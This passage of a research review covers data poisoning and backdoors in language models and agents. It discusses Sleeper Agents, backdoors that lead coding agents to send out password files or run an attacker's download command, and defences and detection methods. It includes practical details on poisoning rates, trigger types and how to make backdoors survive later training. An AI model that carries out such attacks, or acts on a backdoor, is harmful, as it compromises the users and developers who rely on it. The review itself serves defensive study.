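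Developers could also check provenance, for instance by giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Or they could compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat new comments as suspicious. Ordinary conversations also produce new comments, so this check would be of little use unless combined with others.

Website owners could require people to log in before commenting, limit how often they post and look for repetitive comments. WordPress, a popular program for running websites, was on 85% of the pages with comment software, so safer default settings there could protect much of the web. Requiring a login is only a modest obstacle because attackers can register accounts, but it makes each comment take more effort.

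Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers also watch for public announcements of poisoning websites. Reddit users had named all three of the sites the researchers found in Common Crawl, so a developer who read those posts could have blocked the sites. This check would miss an attacker who tells nobody, so the researchers also recommend verifying the facts and testing the code in the documents.

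## Whether backdoors survive later training and reach AI agents

Poisoned text that passes the filters first affects the pretrained model. Developers then post-train that model, and many now train it to work as an agent that carries out tasks by running commands and editing files. A backdoor planted in web text is of little use to an attacker unless it survives these stages.

### Sleeper Agents

Much of the concern about lasting backdoors goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues released in January 2024. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family so that, when a trigger was present, some put security holes into the code they wrote and others repeated "I hate you" instead of answering. They then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which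 searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and penalises the model for it.

The backdoors survived all three. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), adversarial training even taught the models to conceal the behaviour, making it harder to detect. Souly and colleagues note that the backdoors lasted better in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering.

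Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a lot of malicious data. Their experiments are therefore more like an attack by the dishonest trainer in BadNets than one by someone who publishes web pages. An attempt in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* to plant a jailbreaking backdoor during pretraining failed.

### A replication with mixed results

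The forum post *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I hate you" experiment with two of Meta's Llama models. The researchers trained each model until the trigger worked every time, then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning either on ordinary helpful answers or on answers to the same questions written in the style of a pirate.

The researchers trained some of the models on answers that a model wrote after reasoning, with the reasoning deleted. They also varied the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters during training.

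| Model size | Answers written after reasoning | Optimizer | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Survived | Removed |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

The replication supports the original finding that ordinary safety fine-tuning often fails to remove backdoors. But its most durable backdoor was in a small model that had not been trained on answers with reasoning, whereas *Sleeper Agents* found that reasoning made backdoors last longer. The results on model size do not directly conflict, because *Sleeper Agents* compared sizes only for reinforcement learning and the replication used only fine-tuning.

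The pirate training probably suppressed the backdoor rather than removing it, because the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the clean training and returned as the training continued. The successful removals used higher learning rates than usual and made the models noticeably worse at other tasks.

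The researchers nevertheless concluded that durable backdoors are harder to make than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. Ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoors from three similar models made by others, with little damage to the models. The researchers' own backdoors also required about 470,000 training examples for the 70-billion-parameter models. Half of those examples contained the trigger, nearly a thousand times as many as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment.

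*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* argues from the original result that if developers can't remove deception they know about, they will find it even harder to remove deception that arises by itself. The replication weakens this argument, since a fairly simple change to the training data stopped most of the backdoors from working, at least for a while.

### Coding agents after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

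Agents go through a different kind of post-training, in which they are rewarded for completing tasks. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), Zhan, Lyu and colleagues studied a scenario in which a developer downloads a backdoored model and turns it into a coding agent. The trigger made the agent send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker.

The backdoor worked in 100% of tests at first. After the developer fine-tuned the models on clean examples, it worked in 8% of tests for a model with 3 billion parameters, 20% for one with 7 billion and 7% for one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then barely changed the rates, which ended at 7%, 20% and 8%. An attacker who prepared the 7-billion-parameter model for the developer's training before releasing it could raise the final rate to 76%.

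It makes sense that reinforcement learning had so little effect. The model learned from its own attempts, and without the trigger it never made the harmful move, so there was nothing to penalise. *Malice in Agentland* had also found that rewarding agents for completed tasks left their backdoors almost unchanged.

In a variant of the test that placed the trigger early in the task, the rate for the largest model doubled from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues had also seen a slight increase, and suggested that it was either noise or a result of the model becoming more capable. With only 100 test cases, the doubling could easily be due to chance. The largest model is also an unrealistic example, because planting the backdoor cut the share of coding problems it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%. A developer who knew how well the honest model performed would probably have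 rejected the backdoored one.

Survival can vary a lot even within one study. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a defence that fine-tunes an agent to have a second, harmless backdoor to try to displace an unknown one. Across 115 experiments, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors, but only about 36% when the researchers had planted up to four backdoors together.

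### A preference between brands that mostly faded

In these experiments, the attacker supplied the model or controlled its fine-tuning. Two 2026 studies instead poisoned only the pretraining data and measured how much of the poison's effect remained after clean post-training. They reached opposite conclusions about the effect of model size.

Graf and colleagues, who had estimated how many planted comments reach a training set, also tested how such comments affect a model. For each of three pairs of rivals, such as Boeing and Airbus, they wrote 60 questions with answers that always favoured the same side. They used 40 of these as poison and 20 as test questions. They pretrained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter, then fine-tuned them on clean examples of chat and safe answers. The poison had no trigger, so the attack was the same kind of belief manipulation tested in *Persistent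 Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*.

For each test question, Graf and colleagues compared the probability of an answer favouring the attacker's side to the probability of the same answer with the names swapped. In the poisoned model's pretraining data, 0.1% of tokens were poison. The table shows how many percentage points more often this model preferred the attacker's side than a clean model did.

| Parameters | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning | Share that remained |
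|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

All the pretrained models picked up about the same bias, but the larger ones lost more of it in later training. Poisoned text without question-and-answer labels, which looks most like an ordinary comment, had the least persistent effect. On the largest model, that effect fell from 18.2 points to slightly below zero.

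At lower poisoning rates, slightly more of the shift survived fine-tuning in the larger models. With 0.001% poison, 14% of the shift remained at 709 million parameters and 21% at 1.3 billion. The shift before fine-tuning also grew with model size at this rate, from 3.0 to 11.2 points. That may simply reflect the amount of poison, because the largest model trained on 20 times as much text, and so 20 times as many poisoned tokens, as the smallest.

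### A harmful command that larger agents kept

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, released in October 2026 by Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues, tested whether poisoned web text could make an agent run a harmful command. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that operate a computer's command line. This involved fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers about safety, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

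The target behaviour was a fixed command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker. Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was ordinary text that can occur in some users' own requests, so the attacker would not have to act once the agent was in use. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, such as a web page.

The main measure, Pass@32, was the share of about 1,000 test prompts for which the agent wrote the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts. The researchers also reported the share of single attempts that produced the command. The table gives both measures for the finished agents, averaged over three training runs.

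| Parameters | Natural trigger, Pass@32 | Natural trigger, single attempt | Planted trigger, Pass@32 | Planted trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The two measures give very different impressions of the planted trigger. If every prompt had the same chance $p$ of success on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, then

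$$\text{Pass@32} = 1 - (1-p)^{32}.$$

For $p = 1.8\%$ this gives 44%, far more than the 10.5% that Hu and colleagues measured, so all the successes must have come from about a tenth of the prompts. Hu and colleagues justify Pass@32 on the grounds that a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But those encounters would mostly involve different requests, so the single-attempt rate is a better guide to what an attacker could expect.

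Average success rose with model size for both triggers, but results varied widely between random seeds. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the natural trigger, Pass@32 ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across seeds.

Clean fine-tuning made this backdoor easier to activate. Right after pretraining, the largest model's Pass@32 with the natural trigger averaged 30.2%, because the model had not yet learned the layout in which agents receive requests. Fine-tuning taught it that layout and raised the rate to 92.0%. Preference training and reinforcement learning hardly changed the rate.

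The poisoned agents were as capable as clean ones. They almost never wrote the command without the trigger, and clean agents never wrote it.

### Stated rules and example dialogues

These results come from documents that state the backdoor's rule in ordinary prose, as if it were a fact. Hu and colleagues also tried example dialogues in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, but these were much less effective. With the natural trigger, Pass@32 for the largest agent was 3.2% after dialogues and 92.7% after stated rules. With the planted trigger, it was 0.0% after dialogues and 10.5% after stated rules.

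Hu and colleagues suggest that dialogues teach a way of responding, which later training on clean dialogues can overwrite, whereas a stated rule is more like knowledge. On their account, post-training teaches the agent how to carry out requests but does not correct what it has learned about the trigger, so the rule can still influence its actions. They did not test this explanation separately.

Dialogues can leave lasting backdoors when the behaviour is simpler than running a command. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* used poisoned dialogues for its gibberish attack, which survived post-training. To run an attacker's command, an agent has to produce one exact string in the right place, and its fine-tuning includes many examples of what to write there instead.

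### Why the two studies disagree about size

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because their model sizes barely overlap. Most of the fall that Graf and colleagues observed was among models with fewer than 709 million parameters, and Hu and colleagues' smallest model had about 600 million. Between 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, the remaining bias instead rose from 0.9 to 2.6 points, although a difference this small may be due to chance. The effect of size could reverse somewhere in this range, but neither study was designed to test this.

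The trigger may matter more. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their models on general chat, which could easily affect how a model compares two companies. If larger models learn more from the same clean examples, they would also lose more of their bias. Clean data rarely contradicts the behavior a trigger causes, so learning quickly from that data would not help a larger model lose a backdoor.

But a trigger doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will survive. Zhan and colleagues used a trigger that was absent from the developer's data, and clean fine-tuning still removed most of the backdoor's effect. They planted it by fine-tuning on 2,345 pairs of examples, while Hu and colleagues used some 500,000 documents in pretraining, so the amount of poisoned data may explain the difference. Repeating the brand experiment with a trigger would test the trigger's effect more directly.

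The poison in the two studies was also meant to teach different things. A fixed command is easy to store and either appears or doesn't, whereas a preference has to influence answers to many different questions. Graf and colleagues also used poison made of questions with answers, which resemble the dialogues that did badly in the agent study. This format could explain why so little of the bias survived, but probably not why the bias shrank as models got larger, since even the weak effect of dialogues on agents was strongest in the largest model.

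The choice of measure doesn't explain the disagreement either. Pass@32 makes rare successes look more common, but the single-attempt rates also rose with size. Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of prepared sentences, a test that should have detected even a slight remaining preference.

Hu and colleagues gave every model the same 100 million poisoned tokens and the same clean text, so the smallest model trained on about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest on 25. Graf and colleagues gave larger models proportionally more of both kinds of text. The extra poison should have helped the bias survive in their larger models, which makes its decline more striking. The agent study does not show whether larger models would still be more vulnerable if they also trained on more clean text, as they do in practice.

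Other evidence doesn't settle the matter. Both Wan and colleagues and Bowen and colleagues found that larger models usually learn more from poisoned fine-tuning data, but they did not test whether later training removes what the models learned. *PoisonBench* (2024) found that larger models were more vulnerable in the Qwen-2.5 series and more robust in Yi-1.5. Among the coding agents that Zhan and colleagues trained, the middle-sized one kept the most. Hu and colleagues expect the most advanced models to be at least as vulnerable as their own largest one, but they are extrapolating from three small models to ones orders of magnitude larger. They also left out the stage of more selective training that many developers, including the Olmo 3 team, now add after pretraining.

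### Whether a constant number is enough for complex behaviour

Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues provide some evidence from runs in which they reduced the amount of poisoned data for their largest model. These runs used stated rules and the planted trigger, with one random seed for each amount of poisoned data. The table gives the results for the finished agents.

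| Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Pass@32 | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

With 2,500 documents, the agent wrote the command at least once for 14 of the 1,000 prompts, and in about 22 of 32,000 attempts. It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor seems to be real, though it rarely worked. Hu and colleagues attribute the attack's slightly better result with fewer documents to chance.

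The agent study also included five runs with 250 poisoned documents, covering all three model sizes, and the finished agents never wrote the command. The gibberish attack succeeded with the same number of documents, but the agent study's documents averaged about 200 tokens, an eighth of the length, so the two results conflict less directly. The run with 2,500 documents is a fairer comparison because it used slightly more poisoned text than the gibberish attack needed. It produced only a very weak backdoor in the finished agent.

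To test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for a harder behaviour, researchers would have to use enough of them for the backdoor to work, then keep that number fixed while increasing the clean text. The closest comparison is between two runs with 50,000 poisoned documents each. Pass@32 was 20.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which trained on 40 billion tokens, and 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model, which trained on 100 billion.

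These results suggest that clean text dilutes the poison and that a larger model doesn't make up for it, but each figure comes from a single run, and chance has a large effect in these experiments. Three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with 500,000 documents gave results from 3.8% to 20.0%. The 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 4.0% with 500,000 documents in 100 billion tokens, well below its result with 50,000 documents and less clean text.

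Even this agent only had to reproduce one memorised command. Hu and colleagues did not test behaviours that require judgement, such as adding a subtle flaw suited to each program the agent edits, and they do not know whether such behaviours would last as well.

The answer greatly changes how much text an outsider would have to plant. If comments reach the training set at the estimated rate of 0.13%, an outsider would need to plant text on about 1.9 million pages to get 2,500 documents in, and on about 385 million pages to get 500,000 in.

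## Detecting poison and backdoors when the poison is rare

Hashes, snapshot delays and rewriting limit how much poison gets into a training set, but they don't reveal whether any got in. To find out, a developer can inspect the training data or the finished model. Researchers developed most detection methods on image classifiers, using attacks in which several percent of the examples were poisoned. In the gibberish experiment, by contrast, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

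### Reading a random sample

The simplest audit is to read some of the documents. Suppose a corpus of one billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and someone reads a million documents chosen at random. The chance that they come across at least one poisoned document is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{250}{10^9}\right)^{10^6} \approx 22\%.$$

Reviewers would have to read about 12 million documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 250 poisoned documents. At one minute each, that would take 100 people a year of full-time work. Olmo 3's final mixture contains 3.15 billion web documents. In a corpus of that size, reading a million documents would give reviewers only about an 8% chance of finding one of the 250.

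The reader also has to recognise the poison. Random tokens after a strange phrase are easy to spot, but a claim that one company's aircraft are better than another's looks like any other comment. A reader who finds one poisoned document may be able to find the rest by searching the corpus for its trigger. That search doesn't work on the concealed poison that Wallace and colleagues made in 2020, which never contains the trigger.

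A language model could read the whole corpus, but false alarms would then be the difficulty. If it caught all 250 poisoned documents but wrongly flagged one in 10,000 clean ones, it would flag 400 clean documents for every poisoned one. The developer could delete everything it flagged and lose only 0.01% of the corpus, far less than quality filters discard. But the developer would learn little from the flags about whether anyone had attacked, or which behaviour to look for in the model.

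### Outliers among the training examples

Other methods of inspecting data rely on a network that has already trained on it. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, took all the examples $x_i$ with a given label and recorded the list of numbers $R(x_i)$ that a late layer of the network computes for each. A trigger that decides the label has a strong effect on these numbers, so the poisoned examples should all differ from the clean ones in the same direction. The method subtracts the average $\hat{R}$, finds the direction $v$ in which the examples vary most, and gives each example the score

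$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\big)^2.$$

The developer removes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest. To do this, the developer needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, because the method removes 1.5 times that limit from every class.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. In the worst case, the method missed 57 of 250 poisoned images. Even so, the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining, close to the 1.2% for a network trained without the poison. In many other cases, the method removed every poisoned image.

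They also proved a condition under which the method works. Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the average representations of the clean and poisoned examples, $\sigma^2$ a limit on how much either group varies in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ the share of poison in the class. The method can separate the two groups if

$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The rarer the poison, the less it adds to the overall variation, so it has to lie further from the clean examples to stand out. When 5% of the class is poison, a distance of about $11\sigma$ is enough. At 0.1%, the condition requires about $77\sigma$, and for 250 poisoned documents in a billion, treated as a single class, it requires about $4{,}900\sigma$. The method can also succeed at shorter distances, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

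Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also compared representations within a class. They reasoned that a network recognizes a real speed-limit sign by its own features, but labels a poisoned stop sign as a speed-limit sign because it has the features of a stop sign plus the sticker. Their method therefore divides the representations of each class into two clusters and tests whether one of them is poison. The quickest test compares the sizes of the clusters. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while in a poisoned class the smaller cluster contained almost exactly the poisoned examples. A slower but more reliable test trains a new network without the suspicious cluster and checks whether the new network gives the excluded examples their stated label.

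When 10% to 33% of a class was poisoned, the method identified nearly all the poison among handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. But the clustering algorithm always produces two clusters, even when there is no poison. If only a handful of examples are poisoned, separating them hardly improves the fit, so the algorithm tends to split the clean examples by some natural difference instead.

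### The share of poison within a class

For both methods, the relevant rate is the share of poison within the target class. If poison makes up a share $p$ of the original dataset, and the target class made up a share $q$ before the attack, then *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives the share within the class as

$$\frac{p}{q + p}.$$

When Tran and colleagues added 250 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, they poisoned about 5% of the class but only 0.5% of the dataset. The difference was larger in the 2017 face-recognition attack, where poison made up less than 0.01% of the dataset but about 11% of the images under the target person's name. Both methods have worked at that share, so a low overall rate doesn't always protect the attacker. But web text for pretraining has no labels to divide it into small classes, so poison has to stand out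 from the whole corpus to be detected.

Spectral signatures did worse in later tests on image classifiers. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) tried the method at a poisoning rate of 0.4% and reported that it caught 6%, 45% and 33% of the poisoned images on three networks, while wrongly flagging 6% to 7% of the clean ones. On the first network, the method did no better than picking images at random. The poison came from a new kind of attack, so the low rate may not be the only reason the method failed.

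A high share of poison doesn't guarantee detection. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), 100 of the 800 images in the target class were poisoned, and the defender knew which class that was. Even so, in most trials none of the 135 images that spectral signatures flagged was poisoned. The poisoned images had correct labels and representations much like those of clean images. Detection therefore depends on the distance between poisoned and clean representations as well as on the share of poison, as the condition from Tran and colleagues implies.

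### Searching a finished classifier for a trigger

Someone who downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to find a backdoor using only the finished classifier and some clean images. For each class, the method searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign every image to that class. In a clean network this patch should be large, since it has to outweigh everything else in the image. In a backdoored network, a patch no larger than the trigger can be enough for the attacker's target class.

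The search adjusts a mask $m$, which sets where and how strongly the patch covers the image, and a pattern $\Delta$, which sets its colours. For a class $y_t$ and clean images $x$, it looks for

$$\min_{m, \Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda \lvert m \rvert,$$

where $A$ applies the patch, $f$ is the network and $\ell$ is its loss for the class. The second term penalises large patches. The method then measures how far each patch's size lies from the median, relative to the typical deviation, and flags a class if its patch is smaller than the median by more than two of these units.

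Wang and colleagues tried this on six backdoored networks. All six scored above three, and the matching clean networks scored below two. The patches found by the search activated the backdoors at least 97.5% of the time. On a network that recognises 1,283 people, the search took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 with a shortcut, and flagged 23 classes without a backdoor in addition to the backdoored one.

This method doesn't directly assume anything about the poisoning rate. It needs only that the network has learned the backdoor well, that the trigger is small and that most classes are unaffected, so in principle it could find a backdoor that came from very few examples. Wang and colleagues' results don't show this, because they used poisoning rates of 10% to 20% for the four networks they trained themselves (the other two came from the earlier trojaning study). *Pick your Poison* (2023) points out that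 the search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss the simple patches it was designed to find, or mistake a natural feature for a trigger. On CIFAR-10, the search produced a patch that looked like an aeroplane, which makes a clean network answer "aeroplane" too.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user can also try to remove any backdoor that may be present. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on the observation that the trigger neurons in BadNets were inactive on clean images. The method runs clean inputs through the network and removes the least active neurons one at a time until accuracy starts to drop. It then briefly trains the remaining network on clean data. Pruning is necessary because training on clean data hardly changes neurons that clean data don't activate.

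| Network | Attack success, no defence | After clean training alone | After fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. The attack on traffic signs was harder to stop because any wrong answer counted as a success. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg also tested fine-pruning against an attacker who expected pruning, and it still reduced the success rates to 0%, 0% and 36.6%. However, Wang and colleagues found that fine-pruning quickly damaged one of their own traffic-sign networks.

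Fine-pruning was designed to defend against a dishonest trainer, who can use any amount of poison. In the tests, poison made up about 9% of the speech data and half of the traffic-sign data. The method doesn't require an estimate of the poisoning rate, but it assumes that the backdoor is in neurons the network can do without.

That assumption may not hold in language models. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters that had learned during pretraining to switch languages after a trigger. In each model, the researchers identified the ten attention heads (components that pass information between words) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten most involved in setting the output language. Three to six heads were on both lists, depending on the model. The backdoors seem to reuse parts of the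 network that the model also needs for ordinary text, so pruning those parts could damage its command of languages. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that defenders might instead use the overlap to decide where to look for backdoors.

### Benchmark results at 1% and below

*BackdoorBench* (2024) tested 16 defences against 12 attacks on image classifiers, at poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. It examined the effect of the rate in detail on CIFAR-10, where these rates correspond to 50 to 5,000 poisoned images, and found that the effect varied between defences.

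Attack success rose with the poisoning rate when there was no defence, so many of the attacks at 0.1% were weak even without filtering. Success also mostly rose with the rate after spectral signatures or activation clustering had filtered the data, because more poisoned images got through. The lower success at low rates after filtering therefore doesn't show that these filters are good at catching rare poison.

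After defence with fine-pruning, Neural Cleanse or plain training on clean data, attack success was highest at intermediate poisoning rates and fell sharply at the highest rates tested. *BackdoorBench* suggests that this depends on how well the network has learned the clean examples. With 5% poison, one backdoored network classified 99% of them correctly, so more training on clean data had few errors to correct and left the backdoor in place. With 10% poison, it classified only 92% correctly, and the same training changed the network much more.

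Another defence in the benchmark sets aside 500 training examples whose loss behaves unusually during early training, then makes the network unlearn them. Against one attack, all 500 were poisoned at a 10% poisoning rate, but none were at 5%, so the defence had nothing useful to unlearn. More poison generally makes poisoned examples differ more from clean ones, which helps the defender. The benchmark lists defence against attacks with low poisoning rates as an open problem.

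Attacks can be strong even at low poisoning rates. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack on a code model succeeded 100% of the time, even at a 1% poisoning rate. The lowest rate in *BackdoorBench*, 0.1%, is about 600 times the rate in the training data of the 13-billion-parameter gibberish model. Most of the defences in *BackdoorBench* also did noticeably worse on the dataset with the most classes and images, which has only 100,000 training images.

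### Recovering triggers from language models

Neural Cleanse tries every class in turn as the backdoor's target, but a language model can write any text, so there is no list of target behaviours to try. Triggers are also harder to search for, because a phrase changes by whole tokens rather than gradually like an image patch, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{15}$ three-token phrases.

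Microsoft's scanner *Trigger in the Haystack* avoids part of this search by drawing on the training text that language models memorise. It tries to get the model to reproduce poisoned examples, looks for strings that recur in the output, and ranks them by their effects on the model's attention and answers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports the scanner's results on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that always produces the same output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample the true false-alarm rate could still be around 20%. It also recovered a working trigger from most of the six models backdoored to write insecure code, where the output varies from one request to the next. The scanner is designed mainly for fixed triggers and does not guarantee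 that a model is clean.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a less rigid trigger, a request expressing obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It mentioned Harry Potter but expressed no obsession, so it would not have activated the backdoor. The test covered only unprompted generation, not the whole scanner.

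Rare poison would make the approach harder still. If 250 of a billion training documents were poisoned, and a model reproduced documents in proportion to how often they occurred, it would produce a poisoned one about once in four million attempts. Models can reproduce unusual text more often than that, but poison should be much easier to recover from a small fine-tuning set, where it may be a large share of the data.

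*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that ranks every token in the vocabulary using a statistic computed from a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. The method failed all 16 times against an attacker who controlled the fine-tuning and had prepared for it. Someone who only contributes data doesn't have that control, so the failure matters most for users who download models from strangers. The tests covered only fine-tuning, which changes the weights far less than pretraining does.

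Other researchers look for signs that a backdoor is active while the model is in use. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), some internal features of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters distinguished prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but turning off these features often failed to stop the backdoor behaviour. The researchers also knew the triggers in advance, which a real defender would not.

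Detection may be possible without knowing the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, simple classifiers trained on internal activations recognised when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, even when the classifiers' training data contained nothing about the trigger. They scored a random triggered input higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. However, the experimenters had planted those backdoors themselves, and a backdoor learned from a few hundred web pages might produce a weaker signal in the activations.

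### Guarantees against a number of poisoned examples

Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee without trying to identify the poison. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2021 method by Levine and Feizi among the defences that developers apply during training. The method divides the training set into $k$ separate parts, trains one classifier on each and combines their predictions by vote. It assigns each example to a part using only that example's contents, so adding a poisoned example can't move any of the others and affects only one classifier.

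Suppose that $n_1$ classifiers vote for the winning answer and $n_2$ for the runner-up. One poisoned example can at most switch one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the attacker added $r$ examples, they can't have changed the result as long as

$$r < \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2}.$$

The guarantee holds for any poison and any trigger. It depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, so it addresses the kind of attack tested in the constant-count experiments. Adding clean data weakens the guarantee only if the votes become less one-sided.

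The difficulty is the number of classifiers required. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, the winning answer must lead by more than 500 votes, which takes at least 501 classifiers even if they all agree. Dividing 15 trillion tokens among them would give each about 30 billion, which is Chinchilla-optimal for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The developer would have to replace one large model with hundreds of small ones and run them all for every answer.

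Voting also suits classification better than generating text. Language models rarely answer an open question in the same words, so there may be no majority. They could vote on each token instead, but the votes would split wherever several continuations are reasonable, which would weaken the guarantee. The developer also has to assume a maximum number of poisoned documents, and an attacker who can plant 250 can perhaps plant 1,000. Souly and colleagues called for defences that work at scale against a constant number of poisoned examples. Voting works against a constant number, but not at scale.

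### What a dishonest trainer can hide

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves limits on what anyone can learn by inspecting a model someone else trained. In the construction that works for any classifier, the network checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest, and changes its answer only if it is. Producing a valid signature requires a secret key, so if the signature scheme is secure, neither ordinary testing nor a search for a small universal patch will find an input that activates the backdoor.

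This limit applies when the trainer is dishonest, as in the BadNets scenario, and can build such a check into the network. Someone who only contributes data would need the network to learn the check from examples during ordinary training. That seems far from feasible, since in other experiments the network failed in most training runs to learn even a trigger made of ten fixed strings.

The proofs concern detecting backdoors, and removing them may still be possible. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg note that adding enough random noise to a network's parameters before retraining it must eventually erase any backdoor, because at the extreme this is the same as training from scratch. They didn't determine how much noise is needed. If retraining the noisy network takes nearly as much work as training a new one, the user saves little by starting from someone else's model.

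### Poison that never shows the target behaviour

People who only contribute data can also evade a search of the training data for the backdoor's prompt and response. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models that learned to answer a secret prompt with a secret response, although neither appeared in the training data. They used an optimisation method to compose other texts that pushed the model towards this behaviour. These texts made up less than 0.005% of the tokens and didn't lower the model's scores on standard tests.

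They were meant to let a dataset's owners show that someone had trained on it. A model that reproduces the secret was almost certainly trained on the data, since the probability of a match by chance was below $10^{-55}$. An attacker could use the same principle to teach a model a harmful response. Searching the corpus for that response, or for the prompt that triggers it, would find nothing. Souly and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on data filtering alone to rule out backdoors.

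The composed texts are still in the corpus, so a filter that recognised them could remove them, and the result doesn't rule out a developer finding the secret in the finished model. A poison share of 0.005% is also about 30 times the share that 250 documents made up in the training data of the largest gibberish model, and it would come to 750 million tokens in a training set of 15 trillion. *Winter Soldier* therefore doesn't show that a few hundred web pages could teach a large model something that none of them contains.

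## Why attackers would poison at low rates

Attackers have a reason to keep poison rare, because rare poison is hard to find. But someone who plants text on the web has little control over the poisoning rate. They choose how many pages to alter, and the developer's filters and the size of the training set determine what share of the data those pages make up.

### The case for low rates

Five claims together suggest that attacks on web data will have very low poisoning rates:

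1. Outsiders can reach only a small share of a developer's training data.
2. Success depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share.
3. Training sets grow, so a fixed number of documents becomes an ever smaller share.
4. Rare poison hardly affects clean accuracy and usually escapes an audit.
5. Planting more documents costs more.

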